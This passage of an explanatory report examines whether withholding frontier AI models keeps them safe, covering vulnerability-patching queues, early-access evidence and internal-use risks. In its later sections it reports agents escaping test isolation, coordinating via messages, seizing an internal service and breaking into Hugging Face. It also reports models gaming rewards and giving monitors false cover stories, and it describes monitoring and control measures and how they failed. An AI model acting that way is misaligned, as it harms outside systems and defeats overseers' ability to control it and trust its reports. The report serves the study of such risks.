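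Checking a finding takes a lot of work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, rate its severity again, make sure no fix already exists and write a detailed report. The maintainer then has to design a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and people were already flooding them with poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

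Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and confirmed another 827, for a total of 1,357. Maintainers had patched 75 in the roughly six weeks since the launch, or about 12.5 a week. At that rate, patching all 1,357 would take about 109 weeks, or slightly more than two years.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Patches always trail reports, so the early weeks make the rate look too slow. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw, and on 22 May most had used less than half of that. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without a public notice. Serious bugs the model found took two weeks to patch on average, so many more fixes were probably coming. Other errors run in the opposite direction. Anthropic had started scanning before the launch, so the 75 patches may represent more than six weeks of work. The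 calculation also leaves out the 4,450 findings that nobody had assessed. If 62.4% of those are serious, they would add about 2,800 flaws to the queue.

More people to check findings, more money for maintainers, and reports that include a tested patch would all shorten the queue. Companies that own their code can fix it much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say how serious these were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. But it attributed much of the difference to customers repairing their own software and not having to wait for volunteers.

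By September the queue had grown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 (0.8% of all findings) were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 patches (1.6%), and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. His count includes flaws of every severity, whereas the 75 in May were all serious, so the change from 75 to 202 doesn't show how quickly flaws were being fixed.

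According to Garrity's figures, about nine in ten findings had never reached a maintainer, mostly because Anthropic and its contractors had not yet checked and reported them. Maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the findings they did receive. Delay also wasted some of the effort, since in 18 cases someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Many of the findings may matter less than Anthropic first thought. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This gap weakens the claim that early access uncovered a huge number of dangerous flaws. It also means that the queue for urgent repairs is shorter than the totals suggest, provided that someone can identify which flaws belong in it.

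### What early access did for the partners

Large companies with their own security teams should do better than volunteers, and the public record of vulnerabilities suggests that they did. The best evidence comes from a single-author working paper published in November 2026 by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London. He compared 13 Glasswing members (the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM) with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after.

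His method asks whether the members' disclosures grew faster than the Chinese firms' did. In simplified form, he estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between companies, such as Microsoft's size. The month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosures everywhere at once. What remains, β, is the additional growth among firms with access.

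Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that members' disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), with a 95% interval from about 46% to 229%. The average member had disclosed 29 vulnerabilities per month before the launch, so this amounts to about 36 more per month. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison made almost no difference because they had only 10 published vulnerabilities between them.

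Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase was not mainly in trivial bugs. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, increased about as much as those that a crash reveals. Once the average member had access, its own staff found 32 of its published vulnerabilities a month, up from about four. The companies were also not just clearing out old reports, since the typical time between reserving an official number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

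Mosk found no sign that this work slowed repairs. Glasswing members took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that package the Linux operating system also passed on fixes as quickly as before. But the test only includes flaws that somebody had fixed and published, so it leaves out any that a partner found in April and still hadn't repaired in September. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the members, while Anthropic claimed more than 10,000 serious findings in the first month or so. Even if many of those findings turned out to be minor, a large number were probably still waiting for a fix.

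The additional disclosures could also have helped attackers. Mosk cites earlier research that found attacks on a vulnerability increased by several orders of magnitude after it became public. But after the launch, the share of members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share had previously been 1.4%. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of publication.

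The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. For example, if attackers exploit six flaws a month, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.75% when companies go from publishing 400 flaws a month to 800. Mosk thinks something like this happened. When he compared the members with 26 large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly. He can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and he calls the drop in the share suggestive. The figures therefore offer some reassurance that the disclosures did not cause a surge in attacks, but they do not show that Glasswing prevented any.

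It may be too early for such an effect to appear. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and members' products have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Compared with the same 26 companies, the number of members' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. Attackers apparently did not take advantage of these additional flaws, but they might exploit more of them once they have models that write exploits as well as Mythos Preview does.

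Mosk's comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose the members, which are among the largest software companies in the United States and might have been about to find more flaws anyway. But their disclosures were not growing significantly faster than the Chinese firms' before they got the model, and Mosk found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier. Chinese firms also work under different rules. They must report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish the details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened those rules in April 2026, the members would have looked better by comparison, but Chinese disclosures rose from about 157 a month to 193.

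A bigger problem is that the Chinese firms could not use other leading American models either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Glasswing began, and members could use that too. Mosk's figure may therefore include some of the benefit of having any good American model. Two of his other estimates suggest this. After he adjusted for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. That adjustment may go too far, since it attributes the flaws found in March to Opus 4.6, when partners already had Mythos Preview. Members' disclosures also rose by only about 40% in the first two months relative to those of the 26 large companies outside China, most of which could buy the same public models. In one of his two statistical tests, that rise was not significant at the usual 5% level. Early access probably did help the partners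 find more flaws, but "more than doubled" likely overstates what Mythos Preview itself added.

Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches. Even if a company fixes a flaw in a day, its customers can remain exposed for months, so the best available evidence does not cover the last term of the inequality.

### How long the head start lasted

The length of defenders' head start depends on which later model counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, if we leave aside the outsiders who got access on the first day.

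| Event | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
| Anthropic released Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 days |
| Open-weight models match Mythos Preview, if their usual lag holds | August to November | 4 to 7 months |

Defenders had a 63-day head start over attackers who could get past Fable 5's filters, and their head start over other attackers did not end when the model was released. The June suspension then made the model unavailable again for almost three weeks.

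GPT-5.5 arrived much sooner and did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of its first ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. By the time AISI had published these results, the public had access to a model that could sometimes complete the simulated attack.

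Defenders probably had more than sixteen days, though. The simulated network had no one defending it, and GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and was weaker at writing the hardest exploits.

Open-weight models are a better measure of when unskilled attackers catch up, because their safeguards can be removed. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In the simulated network attacks, which take longer, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so defenders were getting less time.

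Adding four to seven months to April gives the dates in the table, but AISI warned against that kind of projection. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and nobody knows whether open-weight developers will match them on the usual schedule. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by the end of that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed the same simulated attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. About 100 days after Glasswing began, an attacker who wanted to break into a small, badly defended network could therefore get some help from Kimi K3, but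 one who wanted a new exploit for a modern browser probably had to wait longer.

When open-weight models catch up, attacks may also become cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

Four to seven months would give a well-organised company time to find a flaw, fix it and persuade most customers to update. Sixty-three days would often be too short, since the conventional 90-day deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April did not expire until 6 July. Both periods are far too short for a two-year queue. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June got less time than the launch partners. They had access for a week before Fable 5 came out, and would have two to five months before open-weight models caught up. Anthropic told them to expect longer, because it thought many other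 companies would have models of this class in six to twelve months.

### Who the head start leaves out

An organisation doesn't need access to Mythos Preview to benefit from it. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Those who miss out are mainly people who depend on software that no partner maintains or who are slow to update.

Some outside software also benefited indirectly. Big companies pay independent researchers, often called bug hunters, for each valid flaw they report. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview and now had to compete with security teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. They kept hunting bugs after the launch, but someone who had previously worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the products of other companies outside China. The numbers are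 small, though. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on members' code, the drop there was about one flaw per person every two years. Part of that drop may also have continued a decline that began before the launch.

Companies in China and Russia had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate. One security reason for this policy is that a Chinese company that found flaws in its own products with the model would have to tell the government about them within two days, possibly before it had a fix. But the exclusion also hurts other countries. Attackers who exploit Chinese products mostly target routers and cameras, which they assemble into large networks of infected devices. People in many countries own such routers, and attackers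 can use those networks against anyone.

The June expansion extended access beyond the United States to countries including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them in June.

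Anthropic searched the code of small open-source projects for flaws and let maintainers apply for access to the model through a separate programme, but maintainers lacked time to deal with the results. Ten serious bug reports in a month add ten tasks to a volunteer's workload, and at least one outside company then knows about weaknesses in software that thousands of people may be using. Anthropic's credits for running the model were worth up to 25 times its donations to open-source security groups. It acknowledged the imbalance in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. It also formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with bug reports.

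US government agencies did not get equal access. Axios reported in April that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a separate body from CAISI that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, did not have it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* repeated the report and added that the White House was working on access for other agencies. CISA keeps one of the main public lists of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and hospitals, utilities and local governments rely on such warnings to decide what to patch first. Leaving CISA out made little sense for a programme meant to help defenders, unless Anthropic or the government had a reason that neither has made public.

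## Is a model safe if it is kept inside the company?

A company that considers a model too dangerous even for vetted partners can reserve it for its own staff. This looks like the most cautious option short of deleting the model, since nobody outside the company can use it. But the step from "not released" to "harmless" depends on two premises:

1. Harm comes only through outside users.
2. The company can contain the model and oversee its own use of it.

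### Harm without outside users

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a model or using it internally. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue a goal nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. Manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will ride in them, but testing an AI model just before release is too late to prevent these harms.

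A company can cut off a hosted model's users and tell its own staff to stop using the model, but the trained parameters still exist, and thieves can take them if security is weak. METR therefore considers training a model much harder to reverse than releasing it, and wants developers to secure the models they have before they build stronger ones.

Apollo Research, another group that evaluates models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) three months later. Companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and Apollo worries that a company might use a misaligned model to do AI research. The model would help design, train and test its own successors, so it could pass its faults on to them or weaken the checks meant to catch those faults. Outsiders might learn of the problem only after the company had lost control.

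Both groups were reasoning about what could happen, and in early 2025 they had little evidence of harm from internal models. There is now more evidence. For example, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer would expect about 21 break-ins in a million similar runs. The rate will differ for other models, and many internal runs give a model no way to reach outside systems. But developers repeat tasks an enormous number of times when they train and test models, so behaviour too rare to appear in a small test can still appear inside the company.

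Ordinary staff use can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, IT Brief New Zealand reported, the model found many stuck programs and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it did anything. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added controls and restored limited access. It said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI noticed the problem while few people were using the model, which is a good argument for starting with few users inside a company as well as outside it.

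### A few people with a private advantage

A model can behave exactly as its owner wants and still create a problem if nobody else knows what it can do. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. It gives the example of image generators. If people know that a computer can produce a realistic photograph of any scene, they can be suspicious of photographs, but they are easier to fool if only the developer and a few malicious users know. Apollo's primer describes a more extreme case, in which a company uses its internal models to gain economic or political power and no one outside notices.

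By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, according to Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). One sign of this was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with a research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified it. Outsiders could therefore check the proof, but they learned little from it about how the model would behave in other work.

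The gap between a company's own models and those available to the public could also grow while the company withholds a model. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If that rate held for six months, a company using a withheld model for research would make almost a year's normal progress before the public saw any of it.

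None of this shows that release is safer, since it would give the same abilities to many more people, including malicious ones. METR also concedes that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves don't know what there is to steal. It proposes telling outsiders more about internal models without releasing the models. It wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, publish how they decide whether to build a stronger model, and protect employees who report problems. In November OpenAI agreed to admit four outside evaluators, as Anthropic had done with METR in October.

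### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test.

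According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a connected group of machines. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

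This incident contradicts the first premise. No outside user asked for the attack, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

The second premise did little better, because OpenAI had several warnings:

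- In May agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May they had used the service to get internet access they were not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed some of this at around that time.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
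- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI found that they had taken it over, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents that carried it out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. It connected the activity to the intrusion on 20 July and began containing the agents.

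Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and a large company investigates many false alarms, but OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's account of May and June is also harder to check than its account of the attack. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

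OpenAI said, based on its own tests after the incident, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If this is right, GPT-5.6 Sol had better safeguards when customers used it than it did in the laboratory. An unreleased model can therefore be more dangerous than a released one if the company removes protections for testing and the isolation then fails.

### OpenAI's pauses

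In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to do whatever earns a reward. This can encourage cheating, because breaking into the system that marks the test may earn the same reward as solving the problem. Training usually rewards persistence too, even when the task is impossible. In one of the May training runs, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that needed files it could not reach, and the agent tried to attack the internal service to get them.

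Pausing this kind of training reduces the risk of such accidents directly. OpenAI imposed the following restrictions after July:

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, security testing and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
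| Training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after simulated escapes; better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Meeting OpenAI's safety criteria |

The August pauses were narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish a figure.

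Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Its new system checks for signs of trouble inside the model as the model produces each piece of text, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, but says the figure varies widely between jobs. At 20%, monitoring would take up about 17% of a fixed computing budget.

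In return, the company hopes to react much faster. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should otherwise stop the work. Meeting both targets would cut the delay from eleven days to about an hour, provided that the monitors flag the activity. The targets are only useful if staff act on the alarms, which they did not do on 27 June.

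On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The new requirements had therefore not blocked every route to the internet, but the monitoring seems to have worked better. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour, and OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

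That halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said that none of the routes to the internet was one that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After repairing the weaknesses, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

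The exercise is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI looked for failures and found them. But OpenAI also judged the results itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the patches by 24 October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), more than three weeks after training resumed. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

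OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also built a central "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

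The isolation is weaker once training ends. OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model wider access to the internet, the company's messages and code, and its internal systems. They do so because a model that can't access their work is of little use. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, blocks against particular actions, and live monitoring. A model that OpenAI keeps internal permanently would be at this stage for most of its existence.

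The pauses allowed time for repairs, and the September halt was short partly because OpenAI knew what it wanted to test. The halt still hurt OpenAI's competitive position enough for the company to cite this as a reason for common standards in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the halt, also proposes a different kind of condition, that a developer document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", the structured argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because unplanned abilities can appear.

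### Anthropic's halt of outside testing

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its models from 23 July, a week before it disclosed its three break-ins. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Twelve days before that post, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. News of Anthropic's own pause made the contrast with OpenAI look much weaker.

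The worry about evaluations was reasonable, because they give a capable model hacking tasks, often with reduced safeguards, and one wrong setting can connect it to real targets. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for its own model's break-in during testing by an outside firm, Irregular. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

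Stopping such tests prevents the accidents they cause, but it also removes a check by people outside the company. The institute's list shows why that check is valuable. Without those tests, the unsanctioned actions would not have happened, but Mythos 5 would have had the same tendencies, and Anthropic's staff and partners would have known less about them. Halting evaluations is therefore most defensible when the company also stops the uses that the evaluations were meant to inform. If it keeps using the model for similar work, much of the risk remains and the company has less warning of it.

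Developers can reduce the risks of outside evaluation without stopping it by cutting off the model's internet access. This makes the tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently when it can reach real systems. If the test environment lacks something a task needs, the model may also be encouraged to look for it elsewhere. Exame reported in November that Anthropic had tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access, which is a narrower restriction than stopping outside evaluation.

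Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company moved technical staff to safety work and began setting up computers that would better protect its models' parameters from theft. According to UNN, it also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The total doesn't show how many were serious, but it suggests that Anthropic had been running its earlier models on systems with many weaknesses. Scripps News reported that Amodei called the company's launch delays "costly".

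Two of the November measures restrict internal use. Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and it will now wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to help build later ones. The wait responds to the danger Apollo described by giving staff time to find a model's faults before the model can affect its successors. But Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Two weeks might be enough to find faults that appear in standard tests, but it is short for the sort that OpenAI found only after its staff had started using a model for long tasks. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

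No rule at Anthropic clearly required any of this. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to ordinary withholding. The company halted the model's rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU. In August, OpenAI had built a test from the hardest tasks in the Hugging Face evaluation and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while the original GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra still fell short on staying within its authorisation, so good behaviour in one version of a model does not guarantee good behaviour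 in the next.

The decision did little to reduce the risk inside OpenAI, where the base model, from which the company builds finished versions, stayed in use. The September halt limited that risk for a few days, but the halt ended on 1 October, while GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased.

In November, OpenAI described the decision as a delay to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria. According to Exame, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, 50 days after halting GPT-6.1. OpenAI was therefore probably without a new flagship model for about that long. It presumably judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the safety criteria that GPT-6.1 had not.

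### Should some models stay internal for good?

A week later, Mills reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared executives would put profit first.

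Her sources were unnamed, so readers can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues agreed with them. Alarmed people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources, and both companies had by then described failures of control that fit their accounts.

The employees' reasons were that models were getting better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false "cover story". One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

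These reasons to doubt that anyone can control the models apply to the company's own staff as much as to its customers. A model reserved for internal use would still work on the company's code and possibly on the next model, where a hidden fault could do the most harm. Stopping training, as some employees wanted, is more consistent with that evidence than withholding the models from the public.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company announced it would keep its next generation internal. OpenAI had begun offering another new model in ChatGPT the day before the report. Six days after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models but did not say the pause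 was permanent.

Some of Mills's sources favoured a compromise in which companies would keep their most powerful models to themselves and sell products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. Customers would get results without being able to direct the model freely, which would reduce misuse. The arrangement would also make the companies dependent on internal models that few outsiders could examine, and give them a commercial reason to keep those models running when something went wrong.

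### What the law requires

Most AI regulation deals with products that people can buy or use, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, also covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

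Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. As enacted, the Act counts a loss of control as such an incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not clearly qualify. The Act sets no minimum level of safety for internal models, and companies don't need permission to start using them.

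Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to models that a company places on the market. A model used purely for internal processes will often fall outside these duties, unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Developers can comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which includes managing severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

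OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the Californian and European rules, and treats loss of control as one of the risks to assess. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. For example, OpenAI requires its safeguards for Critical models during development, even if it doesn't plan to release them.

In November, California also sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta described as about 80 "loss of control" incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A ruling could clarify what a developer owes to people harmed by a model it never released. Amodei wants legislators to settle more of these obligations in advance. On 30 November he called for risk assessments that cover internal models and for mandatory testing by government agencies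 or outside organisations.

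## What developers learn only from public use

A company that withholds a model from the public also gives up whatever it would have learned from people using it. OpenAI treats that loss as a safety problem. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases models step by step to learn from real use. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained in 2023 that, by deploying weaker systems first, the company hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

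### The argument for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment reduces harm if real use reveals failures that pre-release tests miss, and if the developer notices those failures, can reverse them, and acts.

OpenAI's early evidence came from GPT-3, which it began offering to outside programmers in June 2020. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways its staff had not expected or had thought would be rare. Some wanted to advertise dubious medical products, and others wanted to act out racist fantasies.

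OpenAI had also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because earlier propagandists had written long articles. When it allowed longer outputs in a pilot, it found the limit had little effect on violations, and it came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI corrected its assumptions about misuse by observing real use, though it needed only a small pilot to do this for the length limit.

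By 2023 OpenAI was also arguing that it could correct mistakes after release. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that no laboratory could predict every way people would abuse a model. OpenAI therefore offered its best models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and respond. This argument does not apply to open-weight models.

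OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, explains the reasoning behind the policy. OpenAI had once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, which meant treating weak models with outsized caution, and it gave this as the reason for withholding GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so it argued that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

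Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who helped write its 2022 statement, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He saw GPT-2's staged release as an early case of iterative deployment.

Lessons from the public use of one model carry over to the next only if the two are similar enough, and sometimes they aren't. In 2026, OpenAI tested a long-running model with its own staff. When it met a barrier in its test environment, it kept trying for an hour until it found a vulnerability. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers and returned to the user, so public use of them could not have revealed this behaviour.

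The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favour release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company needed feedback from real work to develop its technology further. The argument for release may still be right, but learning what customers prefer does not necessarily teach a company about safety.

### How many conversations it takes

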